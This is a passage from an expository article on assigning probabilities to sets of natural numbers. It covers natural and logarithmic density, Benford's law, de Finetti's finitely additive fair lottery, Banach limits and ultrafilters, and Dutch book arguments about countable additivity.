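R₃ is the running average of R₂, and so on, a process called repeated Cesàro averaging. Each round corresponds to an extra draw. For example, R₂(n) is the probability that a ticket is in the set if someone first draws a cutoff fairly from 1 to n and then draws the ticket fairly from 1 to that cutoff.

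For the numbers that begin with 1, R₁ oscillates between 0.111 and 0.556 in the long run, R₂ between 0.232 and 0.359, and R₃ between 0.278 and 0.320. In the 1960s Betty Flehinger proved that both ends of the range converge to log₁₀ 2 as the number of rounds increases, and to log₁₀(1 + 1/d) for numbers that begin with the digit d. Janvresse and de la Rue proved that after k rounds both ends are within (9/10)ᵏ of the limit. The actual convergence is much faster, since a formula in Jech's paper implies that each round shrinks the main component of the oscillation by a factor of about 2.9.

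However, the averages still oscillate after any fixed number of rounds. This follows from a theorem of G. H. Hardy, which *Dixmier Traces as Singular Symmetric Functionals* quotes in its section of technical results. If the running averages of a sequence converge, and the sequence never falls by more than a fixed multiple of 1/n at step n, then the sequence itself converges. R₁ changes by at most 1/n at step n because only one number joins the count, and the same bound holds for every later round. If R₂ converged, R₁ would therefore have to converge too, and the same argument applies to each later round. Flehinger's result therefore needs two limits: first n goes to infinity within each round, and then the number of rounds goes to infinity.

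The values log₁₀(1 + 1/d) were known before Flehinger. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed in 1881 that the first pages of logarithm tables wore out fastest, and the physicist Frank Benford rediscovered the pattern in tables of data in 1938. Under what is now called Benford's law, about 30.1% of the entries in such tables begin with 1. Janvresse and de la Rue connect the law to the two-step draw. House numbers on a street run from 1 to a maximum that varies by street. If the first digits of the maxima follow Benford's law, so do the first digits of the house numbers. Janvresse and de la Rue prove that no other distribution of leading digits reproduces itself in this way.

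### Weighting each number by 1/k

Logarithmic density reaches the same value with a single limit. Each number k gets weight 1/k, and the density of a set A is

the limit of (1/ln n) × (the sum of 1/k over the members k of A up to n).

For every j, the numbers from 10ʲ to 2 × 10ʲ − 1 have a total weight close to ln 2 (about 0.693), and all the numbers from 10ʲ to 10ʲ⁺¹ − 1 have a total weight close to ln 10 (about 2.303). The numbers that begin with 1 therefore have about the same fraction of the weight at every order of magnitude, ln 2 / ln 10 = log₁₀ 2. Duncan's *Note on the Initial Digit Problem* (1969) proves the corresponding result for every first digit.

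Under equal weights, the numbers from one million to two million outnumber everything before them and can raise the share from 0.111 to 0.556. Under weights of 1/k, the same numbers add 0.693 to a total of 14.39, so the weighted share rises only from 0.312 to 0.344, and later swings keep getting smaller. Under the milder weights of 1/√k, the share keeps swinging between about 0.19 and 0.43.

Heittokangas and Latreuch (2024), in *Asymptotic ψ-density of subsets of positive integers*, study a range of such weights. The upper and lower logarithmic densities of a set, which use weights of 1/k, always lie between its lower and upper natural densities. A set with a natural density therefore has a logarithmic density with the same value. Number theorists use the 1/k weights for first-digit problems. For example, *On the digits of the sum of proper divisors* (2026) uses them to prove that the sum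 of a number's proper divisors follows Benford's law in every base.

Some sets have no logarithmic density either. One is the set of numbers whose digit count begins with 1, meaning those with 1 digit, 10 to 19 digits, 100 to 199 digits, and so on. The numbers with any given digit count have about the same total weight, so the weighted share of this set among numbers with up to D digits is close to the share of numbers from 1 to D that begin with 1. The weighted share therefore swings between 1/9 and 5/9 as before, but far more slowly.

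Janvresse and de la Rue (2011), in *Averaging along Uniform Random Integers*, offer a reason to see logarithmic density as a kind of fair draw. They build a random set by including each number n with probability 1/n, independently of the others. For any n, the largest member up to n is j if j is in the set and j + 1, …, n are not. The probability of that is

1/j × j/(j + 1) × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/n,

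so this largest member is a fair draw from 1 to n. They prove that if a set has a logarithmic density, then with probability 1 the share of the random set's members that lie in it converges to that density. They also note that logarithmic density covers every set that repeated averaging settles, and some others.

### Limits of unequal lotteries

One can also take limits along a family of countably additive distributions instead of finite sets. Each distribution is an ordinary lottery over all the natural numbers, so it gives every set a probability but makes some tickets more likely than others. Along the family, the chance of each single ticket tends to 0. A set's probability is again the limit of its probabilities under these distributions, if that limit exists, and countable additivity again fails.

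The zeta distributions give ticket n the probability n⁻ˢ/ζ(s), where s is greater than 1 and ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 2⁻ˢ + 3⁻ˢ + …, which makes the total 1. Ticket 1 has a 61% chance if s is 2, but only about 1% if s is 1.01. The even numbers have probability 2⁻ˢ, which tends to 1/2 as s falls to 1. At each order of magnitude, the numbers that begin with 1 hold close to

(1 − 2¹⁻ˢ) / (1 − 10¹⁻ˢ)

of the probability. This fraction tends to ln 2 / ln 10, so the limit is again log₁₀ 2. The agreement is no accident: a set has a limit under the zeta distributions exactly when it has a logarithmic density, and the two are equal.

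Number theorists like the zeta distributions because limits of this kind are often easier to prove. *Logarithmic moving averages* (Bingham and Gashi, 2014) gives the example of Dirichlet's theorem of 1837 on primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …. The zeta method shows that the primes divide equally among the sequences with the same step whose terms have no common factor. The corresponding result for natural density was not proved until 1896.

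The geometric distributions give ticket n the probability (1 − x)xⁿ⁻¹, where x lies between 0 and 1, and they flatten out as x approaches 1. The probability of drawing an even number is x/(1 + x), which tends to 1/2. But the probability that the first digit is 1 has no limit. It is about 0.330 when the average number drawn is one million and about 0.271 when the average is 3.4 million, and it returns to these values each time the average grows tenfold.

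A set has a limiting probability under geometric distributions exactly when it has a natural density. A geometric draw is equivalent to choosing a cutoff N with probability N(1 − x)²xᴺ⁻¹, then drawing fairly from 1 to N. As x approaches 1, the cutoff is almost certain to be large, so if the set's share of the numbers from 1 to N converges, its geometric probability converges to the same value. The converse is a Tauberian theorem, meaning one that infers the convergence of a sequence from the convergence of its averages. Heittokangas and Latreuch derive it from a theorem of Jovan Karamata. Combinations of geometric distributions with different rates can approximate a sharp cutoff at N as closely as one likes, so if the set's geometric probabilities converge to one value, its share of the numbers from 1 to N must as well.

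Even fewer sets have a limiting probability under binomial distributions, where the number drawn is the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. *Divisibility and primality in random walks* (2023) includes the theorem that if a set's probability converges as n grows, the set has a natural density equal to that limit. The set of numbers with first digit 1 has no limit. When n is large, the number of heads is nearly always close to n/2, so its first digit is almost certain to be 1 if n is 3 × 10ᵏ and almost certain not to be if n is 10ᵏ.

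| Method | Probability of a first digit of 1 | Sets it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 1 to n | Swings from 0.111 to 0.556 | Those with a natural density |
| Three rounds of averaging | Swings from 0.278 to 0.320 | The same |
| Ever more rounds | log₁₀ 2 | More |
| Weights of 1/k | log₁₀ 2 | More still |
| Zeta distributions | log₁₀ 2 | The same as weights of 1/k |
| Geometric distributions | Swings from 0.271 to 0.330 | Those with a natural density |
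| Binomial distributions | Swings from 0 to 1 | Fewer |

PrimePages' *Does Benford's Law Apply to Primes?* points out that such methods give more weight to small integers, so one might suspect that log₁₀ 2 comes from this bias. Under every zeta distribution, ticket 1 is more than twice as likely as ticket 2, and the ratio approaches 2 as s falls to 1. The lottery is fair in the limit only in the sense that both probabilities tend to 0. Geometric distributions do better, since the ratio between the probabilities of any two tickets approaches 1.

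But the bias cannot be the whole explanation, because repeated averaging reaches log₁₀ 2 without it. In the second round, when n is one million, ticket 1 has a chance of 14.39 in a million and ticket 2 has a chance of 13.39 in a million. The ratio of these chances approaches 1 as n grows, in this round and every later one.

### Why log₁₀ 2

The value also follows from a rule about halving, without any averaging. Suppose someone draws a number fairly, halves it and rounds down. Every positive result comes from exactly two numbers, so the result should also be a fair draw. Jech reports that any finitely additive probability on all sets of natural numbers that obeys this rule gives first digits the probabilities in Benford's law.

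Let p be the probability that the number drawn begins with 1. By the rule, half the number, rounded down, also begins with 1 with probability p. This happens when the number drawn begins with 2 or 3, so a first digit of 2 or 3 also has probability p. Halving again shows that a first digit from 4 to 7 has probability p. The same holds for the ranges 8 to 16, 16 to 32 and so on, where "8 to 16" means all numbers from 8 × 10ᵏ up to 16 × 10ᵏ.

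Ten of these ranges, from 1 to 2 up to 512 to 1,024, pass through all the first digits three times and start a fourth pass. Each full pass has probability 1, so 10p lies between 3 and 4. A hundred ranges make 30 full passes, so p lies between 0.30 and 0.31. A thousand make 301, which narrows this to between 0.301 and 0.302. Only log₁₀ 2 satisfies the bounds for every number of ranges.

The families with cutoffs at 10ᵏ break the halving rule, since they assign probability 1/9 to a first digit of 1 and probability 2/9 to a first digit of 2 or 3. The rule is therefore an extra assumption, and it depends on the order of the numbers because it pairs each even number with the odd number after it.

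### Weak thinnability

Kerkvliet and Meester propose a more general condition, which they motivate by conditioning on subsets. As in Rényi's approach, if we learn that the winner lies in a particular finite set, it should be a fair draw from that set. They want something similar for infinite sets, so that if we learn that the winner lies in an infinite set C, its position within C should be a fair draw from 1, 2, 3, ….

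To state this, they write C∘A for the members of C whose positions in C belong to A. If C is the odd numbers and A is the squares, C∘A contains the 1st, 4th, 9th and 16th odd numbers and so on, which are 1, 7, 17, 31, …. Given that the winner is in C, the probability that it is in C∘A should be the probability of A. Multiplying by the probability of C gives

P(C∘A) = P(C) × P(A).

A probability is weakly thinnable if, for every C with a natural density and every A that has a probability, C∘A also has a probability and this equation holds, and if it meets two technical conditions. The first is that A is at least as probable as B whenever, for every n, A has at least as many members as B among the first n numbers. The second is that the set of all numbers from any given point onwards has probability 1.

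It follows that shifting a set leaves its probability unchanged, because if C is all the numbers above 5, C∘A is A shifted by 5. Doubling every member of a set halves its probability, because if C is the even numbers, C∘A is A with every member doubled. Together these properties give the halving rule, and with it a probability of log₁₀ 2 for the numbers that begin with 1. Kerkvliet and Meester also prove that the probability of a set always lies between its lower and upper densities, so weakly thinnable probabilities agree with natural density wherever it exists.

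They then identify exactly which sets get the same value from every weakly thinnable probability. If each number k has weight 1/k, a set holds some share of the total weight in the window from x to Dx. The set qualifies if and only if this share approaches a single value as D grows, at the same rate wherever the window starts. That value is the set's logarithmic density. The numbers that begin with 1 qualify, because they always hold close to log₁₀ 2 of the weight in a window that spans many powers of ten.

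A set's logarithmic density does not always determine its probability. One example is the set of numbers with 11 digits, with 101 or 102 digits, with 1,001 to 1,003 digits, and so on. These digit counts become so rare that the set has logarithmic density 0, but it contains every number in longer and longer runs of consecutive digit counts. Kerkvliet and Meester's construction yields one weakly thinnable probability that assigns the set probability 0 and another that assigns it 1.

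Restricting C to sets with a natural density weakens the original motivation, which would apply to every C that has a probability. But the stronger version, without this restriction, fails. Let A be the numbers with an odd number of binary digits, and B the numbers with an even number. Both have probability 1/2, so A∘B should have probability 1/4, but its logarithmic density is about 0.257. Kerkvliet and Meester say they want a notion of uniformity that fixes the probabilities of many sets, rather than the strongest notion. The condition also assumes the usual order of the tickets, which determines both natural density and positions within C.

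They leave open whether their condition about comparing A and B is redundant, and they know of no useful way to measure how much larger their class is than the class of sets with a natural density. The larger class is still not an algebra. A weakly thinnable probability can be extended from this class to all sets of natural numbers, but for each set outside the class, some extensions give different probabilities.

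## Giving every set a probability by dropping countable additivity

De Finetti's theory gives every set of natural numbers a probability, including sets that have no natural density. It keeps finite additivity, gives each ticket probability zero and drops countable additivity. But it allows many different fair lotteries, which can assign very different probabilities to a set without a density. For example, the set of numbers whose first digit is 1 has probability 0 in some of these lotteries and probability 1 in others.

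### De Finetti's theory and his reasons

De Finetti took a probability to be a person's degree of belief, shown by the prices at which they would buy or sell bets. He required only that no finite combination of these bets be certain to lose money. According to Regazzini, he derived finite additivity from this requirement. He also proved that probabilities that meet the requirement for some events can be extended to any larger collection of events and still meet it. Natural density meets the requirement, so it can be extended to all sets of natural numbers.

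De Finetti did not think a person's beliefs had to match natural density. In *On the Probability Concept* (1933), he had no mathematical objection to defining the probability that an integer is divisible by 7 as the limiting frequency 1/7. But he thought "frequency" would be a better word if the number was not meant to guide anyone's expectations.

De Finetti's case for the theory rests partly on the lottery itself. Wenmackers reports that he saw no principled reason to forbid a person from spreading their belief evenly over a countable infinity of possibilities. He also found it bizarre that, under countable additivity, a sequence of probability distributions can have a limit that is not a distribution. For example, in a fair lottery on the numbers from 1 to n, the chance of each ticket tends to zero as n grows, but no countably additive distribution gives every ticket zero. In his theory,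 the limit of a sequence of probabilities is always a probability.

Fréchet hoped to save countable additivity by denying probabilities to some events. De Finetti replied with an example that needs only intervals. Suppose someone draws fairly from the points 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The interval from 1/2 to 1, without its lower end, contains only the point 1, so it has probability zero. The interval from 1/3 to 1/2, again without its lower end, contains only the point 1/2, so it also has probability zero, as does each later interval. Together these intervals cover everything from 0 to 1, without 0 itself, so their union has probability 1, but countable additivity would make it zero. Intervals are ordinary events, so excluding strange sets would not remove the conflict.

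### Is countable additivity an arbitrary place to stop?

De Finetti argued that any intuition that supports adding infinitely many probabilities also supports adding uncountably many. Almost nobody accepts that stronger rule, because it would forbid a uniform draw from an interval. He concluded that stopping at countable additivity is arbitrary.

Easwaran, in *Why Countable Additivity?*, answers with a principle that supports countable additivity but not the stronger rule. If two lotteries have the same tickets and one winner each, the second cannot give every ticket a better chance than the first. Otherwise every ticket-holder would prefer the second lottery, even though it has no more winners. But a lottery that gives the tickets chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives every ticket a better chance than de Finetti's lottery does. Both sides accept this lottery as a probability distribution,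 so Easwaran rejects de Finetti's.

The same objection does not apply to a uniform draw from an interval. A rival distribution would have to give every point a positive chance, which is impossible. For each positive whole number n, at most n points can have a chance of 1/n or more, so the points with a positive chance can be put in a list, and no list contains every point in the interval.

This shows that the stopping point need not be arbitrary, but it is less clear that it refutes the fair lottery. With finitely many tickets, the principle holds because raising every chance would raise the total above 1. De Finetti denied that the total is the sum of the tickets' chances when there are infinitely many tickets, so he had no reason to accept the principle in that case.

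### Extending natural density with a Banach limit

For a set whose share of the numbers from 1 to n never settles, one remedy is a generalised limit, which assigns a value to every bounded sequence whether or not it converges. The Banach limit, named after the mathematician Stefan Banach, has four properties that matter here:

- A convergent sequence gets its ordinary limit.
- Adding two sequences term by term adds their values.
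- If every term is at least a and at most b, so is the value.
- Dropping the first term leaves the value unchanged.

For example, dropping the first term of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … gives 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so both sequences have the same value. Their sum is 1, 1, 1, …, which has the value 1, so each has the value 1/2.

Wenmackers and Horsten describe how to turn such a limit into a probability. They take a set's share of the numbers from 1 to n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and define the set's probability as the generalised limit of this sequence. The shares all lie between 0 and 1, so every set gets a probability. If a set has a natural density, that is its probability, so each ticket gets zero and the even numbers get 1/2. If two sets don't overlap, their shares add up at every n, so their probabilities add up too.

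The existence of a Banach limit follows from the Hahn–Banach theorem, which extends a rule from some sequences to all of them. Convergent sequences already have values, so the extension starts with a sequence that does not converge, such as the shares of the numbers that begin with 1. The four properties allow any value from 1/9 to 5/9 for this sequence, and choosing one also fixes the values of all its combinations with convergent sequences. The process then repeats with another sequence that still has no value. The theorem guarantees that a permissible value exists at every step.

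### Extending it with an ultrafilter

An ultrafilter determines these choices by classifying each set of cutoffs as large or not large. For every set of natural numbers, exactly one of the set and its complement is large. The overlap of two large sets is large, and so is any set that contains a large set. The ultrafilters used here are "free", meaning that no finite set is large.

The limit of a sequence is then the number L such that, for any margin of error, the terms within that margin of L occur at a large set of positions. We can find L for a set's shares by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 1. At the first step, either the cutoffs with a share below 1/2 form a large set, or the rest do. We keep the half that goes with the large set and split it again in the same way. The ranges shrink to a single number, which is L.

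Suppose an ultrafilter counts the set of powers of ten as large. At these cutoffs, the share of numbers that begin with 1 approaches 1/9, so the limit along the ultrafilter is 1/9. An ultrafilter that counts the set 2, 20, 200, … as large gives 5/9 instead. No ultrafilter can count both sets as large, because they have no members in common.

Other ultrafilters give every value in between. Schirokauer and Kadane point out in *Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers* that a set's share changes by at most 1/n at step n. As the share swings between 1/9 and 5/9, it therefore passes closer and closer to each number in between, so there is a sequence of cutoffs along which it converges to that number.

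### Why nobody can write one down

Many ultrafilters count the powers of ten as large, and they can give the same set different probabilities. Each one also counts either 10, 1,000, 100,000, … or 100, 10,000, 1,000,000, … as large, but not both. The numbers with an odd number of digits get probability 10/11 in the first case and 1/11 in the second. Specifying an ultrafilter completely involves uncountably many such choices, which must all be consistent with one another.

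The axiom of choice guarantees that a complete set of decisions exists. Under this axiom, one member can be chosen from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even if no rule describes the choice. Kerkvliet and Meester note that a weaker principle is enough to prove that free ultrafilters exist, but that the standard axioms of set theory without any form of choice are not.

In *The uniform distributions puzzle*, Lauwers (2009) proved that no method can avoid this. Lauwers starts with a finitely additive probability that is defined on every set of natural numbers and gives each number probability zero, and uses it to colour each infinite set red or blue. An infinite set with members a, b, c, d, … in increasing order determines blocks of numbers from a to b − 1, from c to d − 1, and so on. The set is red if the union of its blocks has probability above 1/2, and blue otherwise.

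Removing the smallest member turns the blocks into gaps and the gaps into blocks, so it changes the colour unless the blocks and the gaps each have probability 1/2. In that case, we can merge every second gap into the blocks by leaving out some members of the set. There are two ways to do this, and at least one raises the probability of the blocks to 3/4 or more. Every infinite set therefore has an infinite subset of the other colour.

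In 1977 the set theorist Adrian Mathias showed that no such colouring exists in a certain model of set theory. That model satisfies all the standard axioms except the axiom of choice. It also satisfies dependent choice, a weaker axiom that allows an endless series of choices made one after another. These axioms therefore cannot prove that a fair lottery on all sets of natural numbers exists. Lauwers concludes that existence theorems do not help a computer scientist who wants to use such a distribution. However, the difficulty comes from requiring a probability for every set, and calculating that the multiples of 7 have density 1/7 does not require the axiom of choice.

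### Three kinds of uniformity

Giving every ticket probability zero is a weak requirement. One probability that meets it assigns 1 to every set in a nonprincipal ultrafilter and 0 to every other set. All tickets are then equally likely, but the even numbers have probability 0 or 1.

Kadane and O'Hagan (1995), in *Using Finitely Additive Probability*, looked for conditions closer to what people mean by a random integer. They considered two, and Schirokauer and Kadane later added shift invariance:

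- **Uniform remainders**: for every m, each remainder class on division by m has probability 1/m.
- **Shift invariance**: moving every member of a set by one leaves its probability unchanged.
- **Agreement with density**: every set with a natural density has that density as its probability.

Schirokauer and Kadane proved that agreement with density implies shift invariance, that shift invariance implies uniform remainders, and that neither converse holds. Shift invariance implies uniform remainders because shifting by one turns each remainder class modulo m into another, so all m classes are equally likely.

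More surprisingly, agreement with density implies shift invariance even for sets that have no density. Let E be any set of even numbers, and let H be the set of odd numbers n for which n + 1 is not in E. Together, E and H contain exactly one number from each of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, ..., so their union has density 1/2. If we shift E down by one, the shifted set and H together make up all the odd numbers, which also have density 1/2. H has the same probability in both cases, so E and the shifted set must have the same probability too. A similar argument works for sets of odd numbers, and the result extends to every set because every set is made up of an even part and an odd part.

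The implications do not hold in reverse. For example, let B contain the first n numbers from each square n² onwards: 1; 4, 5; 9, 10, 11; and so on. B has density 1/2, but its runs of consecutive numbers and the gaps between them both grow without limit. A shift-invariant probability based on the runs gives B probability 1, while one based on the gaps gives it 0.

Let T be the set 1, 4, 7, 11, 15, 19, 24, …, whose steps are 3 twice, 4 three times, 5 four times and so on. For any k, shifting T by 0, 1, …, k − 1 produces k copies that eventually stop overlapping. A shift-invariant probability must give all k copies the same value, which is at most 1/k, so T has probability 0. But T has members in every remainder class for every m, so a probability that only has to be uniform over remainders can give T any value from 0 to 1.

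| Set | Agreement with density | Shift invariance | Uniform remainders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Squares | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Numbers that begin with 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Schirokauer and Kadane do not call any of the three conditions correct. They leave the choice to whoever needs a uniform distribution.

### How far the values can spread

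The share of the numbers from 1 to n that begin with 1 never stays outside the range from 1/9 to 5/9. The bottom row of the table has a wider range because a probability can agree with natural density without being a limit of such shares. One example is a generalised limit of a set's share of the windows from 20 to 99, from 200 to 999, from 2,000 to 9,999 and so on. If a set has density d, it contains about 10,000d of the numbers up to 10,000 and about 2,000d of those up to 2,000, so it contains about 8,000d of the 8,000 numbers in the third window, and its share of the windows also approaches d. But no number in these windows begins with 1, so the numbers that begin with 1 get probability 0. Windows from 10 to 19, from 100 to 199 and so on give them probability 1, and mixing the two probabilities gives every value in between.

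Schirokauer and Kadane prove the same result, by a different argument, for a set whose share varies only between 1/2 and 2/3. According to Kerkvliet and Meester, every set without a density can get different probabilities from different extensions of density. Their stronger condition, weak thinnability, rules out both families of windows and gives the numbers that begin with 1 the single probability log₁₀ 2.

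Kadane and O'Hagan found a general test for whether probabilities for some sets can be extended to all sets. The test compares pairs of finite lists of sets that already have probabilities. If every number belongs to at least as many sets on the second list as on the first, the probabilities on the second list must add up to at least as much as those on the first. An extension exists exactly when every pair of lists meets this condition. Natural density passes the test because one can count each list's memberships among the numbers from 1 to n, divide by n and take the limit.

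The same kind of comparison gives bounds on individual sets. If remainders are uniform, a set with members in only r of the m remainder classes has a probability of at most r/m. The squares occupy 2 of the 3 classes on division by 3, 3 of the 5 on division by 5, and 4 of the 7 on division by 7. They therefore occupy 24 of the 105 classes on division by 105, so their probability is at most 24/105, or about 0.23. Using more primes lowers this bound towards 0.

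In *Well-distributed sequences and Banach density*, Fremlin (2011) calls the highest value that a shift-invariant probability can give a set the set's upper Banach density. This is the limit, as D grows, of the largest share that the set has in any window of D consecutive numbers. The lowest value is the corresponding limit of the smallest share.

The choice of condition also affects the probability that two random integers have no common factor, which a well-known result in number theory gives as 6/π², or about 0.61. *On the probability that two random integers are coprime* (Lei and Kadane, 2018) confirms this value for probabilities that agree with limiting frequencies of pairs, but shows that shift invariance and uniform remainders allow any value from 0 to 6/π². Shift invariance allows 0 because the grid of all pairs contains squares of every size in which each pair has a common factor.

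Spece and Kadane (2020), in *Prime Residue Class of Uniform Charges on the Integers*, find that the set of primes can have any probability from 0 to 1/2 if remainders must be uniform only on division by primes. This condition gives the multiples of 2 and of 3 their usual probabilities but does not guarantee that the multiples of 6 have probability 1/6. The usual argument that the primes have probability 0 also needs uniform remainders on division by products of primes, such as 6.

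### What mathematics loses

In a passage that Wenmackers quotes, Kolmogorov called countable additivity an arbitrary restriction and wrote that researchers had found it "expedient in researches of the most diverse sort".

The strong law of large numbers depends on countable additivity. It says that if someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads converges to 1/2 with probability 1. De Finetti found a counterexample within his own theory, and Regazzini reconstructs it. In the case of a fair coin, someone draws a number N in a fair lottery over the natural numbers, tosses the coin N − 1 times, then records heads once and tails forever after. N is greater than a million with probability 1, so the first million results have exactly the probabilities of fair tosses, as does any other finite number of initial results. But whatever N is, the sequence ends in unbroken tails, so the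 proportion of heads converges to 0 with probability 1.

A finite version of the law still holds without countable additivity. For any margin and any probability below 1, there is a number n such that, for every m, the proportion of heads stays within that margin of 1/2 from toss n to toss n + m with at least that probability. According to *Beyond finite additivity*, de Finetti considered such versions strong enough. But he regretted having to weaken one of his own theorems, which said that the path of a randomly moving particle almost certainly has no definite speed at any moment. He told Fréchet that he would be very happy if someone gave him a good argument for the axiom.

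In 2014 the philosopher Colin Howson called de Finetti's case against countable additivity "unanswerable", but in *Beyond finite additivity*, published after his death, he argued for a weaker axiom that still rules out the fair lottery. Under this axiom, if each statement on an infinite list has probability 1, then the probability that they are all true is also 1. Howson's reason is that certainty should carry over from premises to whatever follows from them. In de Finetti's lottery, "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on each have probability 1, but they cannot all be true.

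This is a serious drawback, but Howson's rule also needs a restriction. In a uniform draw from an interval, each point is equally certain not to come up, yet some point does. Howson therefore applies the rule only to countable lists. He defends this restriction by pointing out that nobody measures a single point, only an interval around it, and an interval can be divided into only countably many smaller intervals.

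### Do the zeros add up to one?

Jaynes put the objection bluntly when he asked whether anyone believes that "an infinite number of zeroes can add up to one", and he called finite additivity a devious way of answering yes.

In de Finetti's theory, the zeros add up to 0, as in ordinary arithmetic, and not to one. The probability that some ticket wins is 1 because a draw is certain to produce a winner. Only countable additivity would require this probability to equal the sum. Wenmackers therefore finds no inconsistency, though she grants that the result may feel paradoxical.

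Jaynes also objected that the theory takes limits in the wrong order, and this criticism is harder to dismiss. In a lottery on the numbers from 1 to n, each ticket has a chance of 1/n, and the chances add up to 1 for every n. Replacing each chance with its limit, zero, discards the fact that the chances shrink exactly as fast as the number of tickets grows. It also erases the differences in probability between finite sets, which is why a player in God's lottery seemed to have no reason to prefer 999,900 tickets to 100.

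## Betting and learning when countable additivity fails

De Finetti identified probabilities with betting prices. On this view, someone who gives every ticket probability zero will sell, for nothing, a bet that pays 1 if ticket 1 wins, and will do the same for every other ticket. One ticket is certain to win, so they are certain to lose 1.

### The Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. In 1999 the philosopher Jon Williamson used one to argue that rational degrees of belief must be countably additive. Suppose the chances of the tickets add up to some number s below 1, and someone sells a bet on each ticket, priced at that ticket's chance, that pays 1 if the ticket wins. The seller takes in s and pays out 1, so they lose 1 − s whichever ticket wins. In de Finetti's lottery s is 0, so the loss is 1, the largest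 possible.

Easwaran noticed that this argument would also rule out a uniform draw from an interval, which most people want to allow. Someone who gives away a bet on every point in the interval also loses 1.

He avoids this by adopting the philosopher Brian Skyrms's suggestion that people need only accept bets that are strictly better than fair. The buyer must then pay something for each bet, but in the lottery the payments can be tiny. If the buyer pays 1/3 for the bet on ticket 1, 1/9 for ticket 2, 1/27 for ticket 3 and so on, the total is 1/2, and the seller still loses 1/2. With an interval, the buyer would have to pay a positive amount for each of uncountably many points, and those payments would add up to infinity. The revised argument therefore supports countable additivity but not the stronger rule.

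De Finetti knew that his lottery was open to a Dutch book. According to *Beyond finite additivity*, he replied that all such arguments assume that bets which are fair separately are also fair together. He accepted this as an approximation for small stakes and a few bets, though it is not strictly true because people dislike risk. The arguments for the finite axioms need at most three bets at a time. The book against the lottery needs infinitely many, and de Finetti thought that extending the assumption that far begged the question, so his own requirement covers only finite combinations of bets. For example, someone who gives away bets on the first million tickets loses only if one of those tickets wins.

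That reply is consistent, but the price is still odd, because even a single free bet on ticket 5 can lose the seller money and can never earn them any.

De Finetti also proposed a test of coherence that involves no betting. A forecaster assigns each event a probability and receives a penalty, called the Brier score, equal to the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasts fail the test if some rival set of forecasts has a total penalty lower by at least a fixed margin, whatever happens. De Finetti proved that this test and the betting test agree for finitely many events. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, showed that they can disagree for infinitely many, because forecasts that violate countable additivity can still pass the Brier test.

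In the lottery, a forecaster who gives every ticket 0 receives a penalty of 1 whichever ticket wins. A rival who forecasts 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on receives a penalty of only 1/3 if ticket 1 wins and 5/6 if ticket 2 wins, but 13/12 if ticket 3 wins, and still more for later tickets. Every other rival's penalty also exceeds 1 if a late enough ticket wins, because its forecasts must shrink towards 0 to keep the total penalty finite. Anyone who takes the Brier score as the test of rational belief therefore has no grounds for rejecting de Finetti's zeros.

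### Which infinite books count

The philosopher Vann McGee gave a different reason to distrust infinite collections of bets: they can be used to exploit people whose beliefs are countably additive. His example uses repeated tosses of a fair coin. Each row of the table shows what one bet pays, depending on when tails first appears.

| | Tails on toss 1 | First tails on toss 2 | First tails on toss 3 |
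|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each bet has an expected gain of 1. Bet 2, for example, loses 4 with probability 1/2 and wins 12 with probability 1/4. But as the series continues, the next bet cancels each win, and the bettor always ends up losing 1. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew concluded that losing to an infinite book doesn't show that a bettor is irrational, since nobody can avoid it.

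Lopez-Wild replies in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* that McGee's book is defective because the first n bets have an expected gain of n, yet all the bets together lose 1. He proposes allowing only infinite collections of bets in which the expected value of the first n bets approaches that of the whole collection as n grows.

However, by de Finetti's own probabilities, the book against the lottery also fails this test. The first n free bets have an expected value of 0 for every n, while all of them together lose 1. A theorem of the statistician David Freedman, which Lopez-Wild builds on, provides a better test by requiring a fixed limit on how much the bettor can have won or lost after any number of bets. The book against the lottery meets this requirement because the person selling the free bets is never down by more than 1, but McGee's book does not, because its running totals grow without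 limit. With this restriction, infinite books exploit only people who violate countable additivity. De Finetti could still object that the restricted test assumes infinitely many fair bets make a fair package.

### Comparing tickets without pricing them

Bartha takes the Dutch book seriously and instead gives up assigning probability zero to each ticket. In his view, no price for a bet on a single ticket is right. Any positive price is too high, because every ticket would need the same price, and zero is too low, because a free bet might pay off. But someone can still regard two tickets as equally good.

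He expresses this with a relative betting quotient. Suppose someone thinks it fair to receive k if A happens and pay 1 if B happens. Their relative betting quotient for B compared with A is then k, meaning they treat B as k times as likely as A. The quotient is 1 for one ticket compared with another, 10 for the first ten tickets compared with ticket 1, and 9,999 for the 999,900 tickets in God's lottery compared with the 100.

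If these quotients avoid finite Dutch books, they have most of the usual properties of probability, including finite additivity. An ordinary probability is the special case where A is certain. In this sense, the even numbers can have probability 1/2, but a single ticket has no probability. There is also no quotient for "some ticket wins" compared with ticket 1, because it would have to be larger than every finite number. Countable additivity therefore does not apply to the individual tickets. Bartha concludes that the axiom holds wherever people have ordinary betting prices, and that the lottery is not a counterexample.

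This removes the original Dutch book, but another infinite one remains. Suppose someone agrees to pay 1/2 if ticket 1 wins and receive 1/2 if ticket 2 wins. They also agree to pay 3/4 if ticket 2 wins and receive 3/4 if ticket 3 wins, and so on with 7/8, 15/16 and later terms. They consider each exchange fair, but together the exchanges lose them 1/2 if ticket 1 wins, 1/4 if ticket 2 wins, 1/8 if ticket 3 wins, and so on, so they lose whichever ticket wins.

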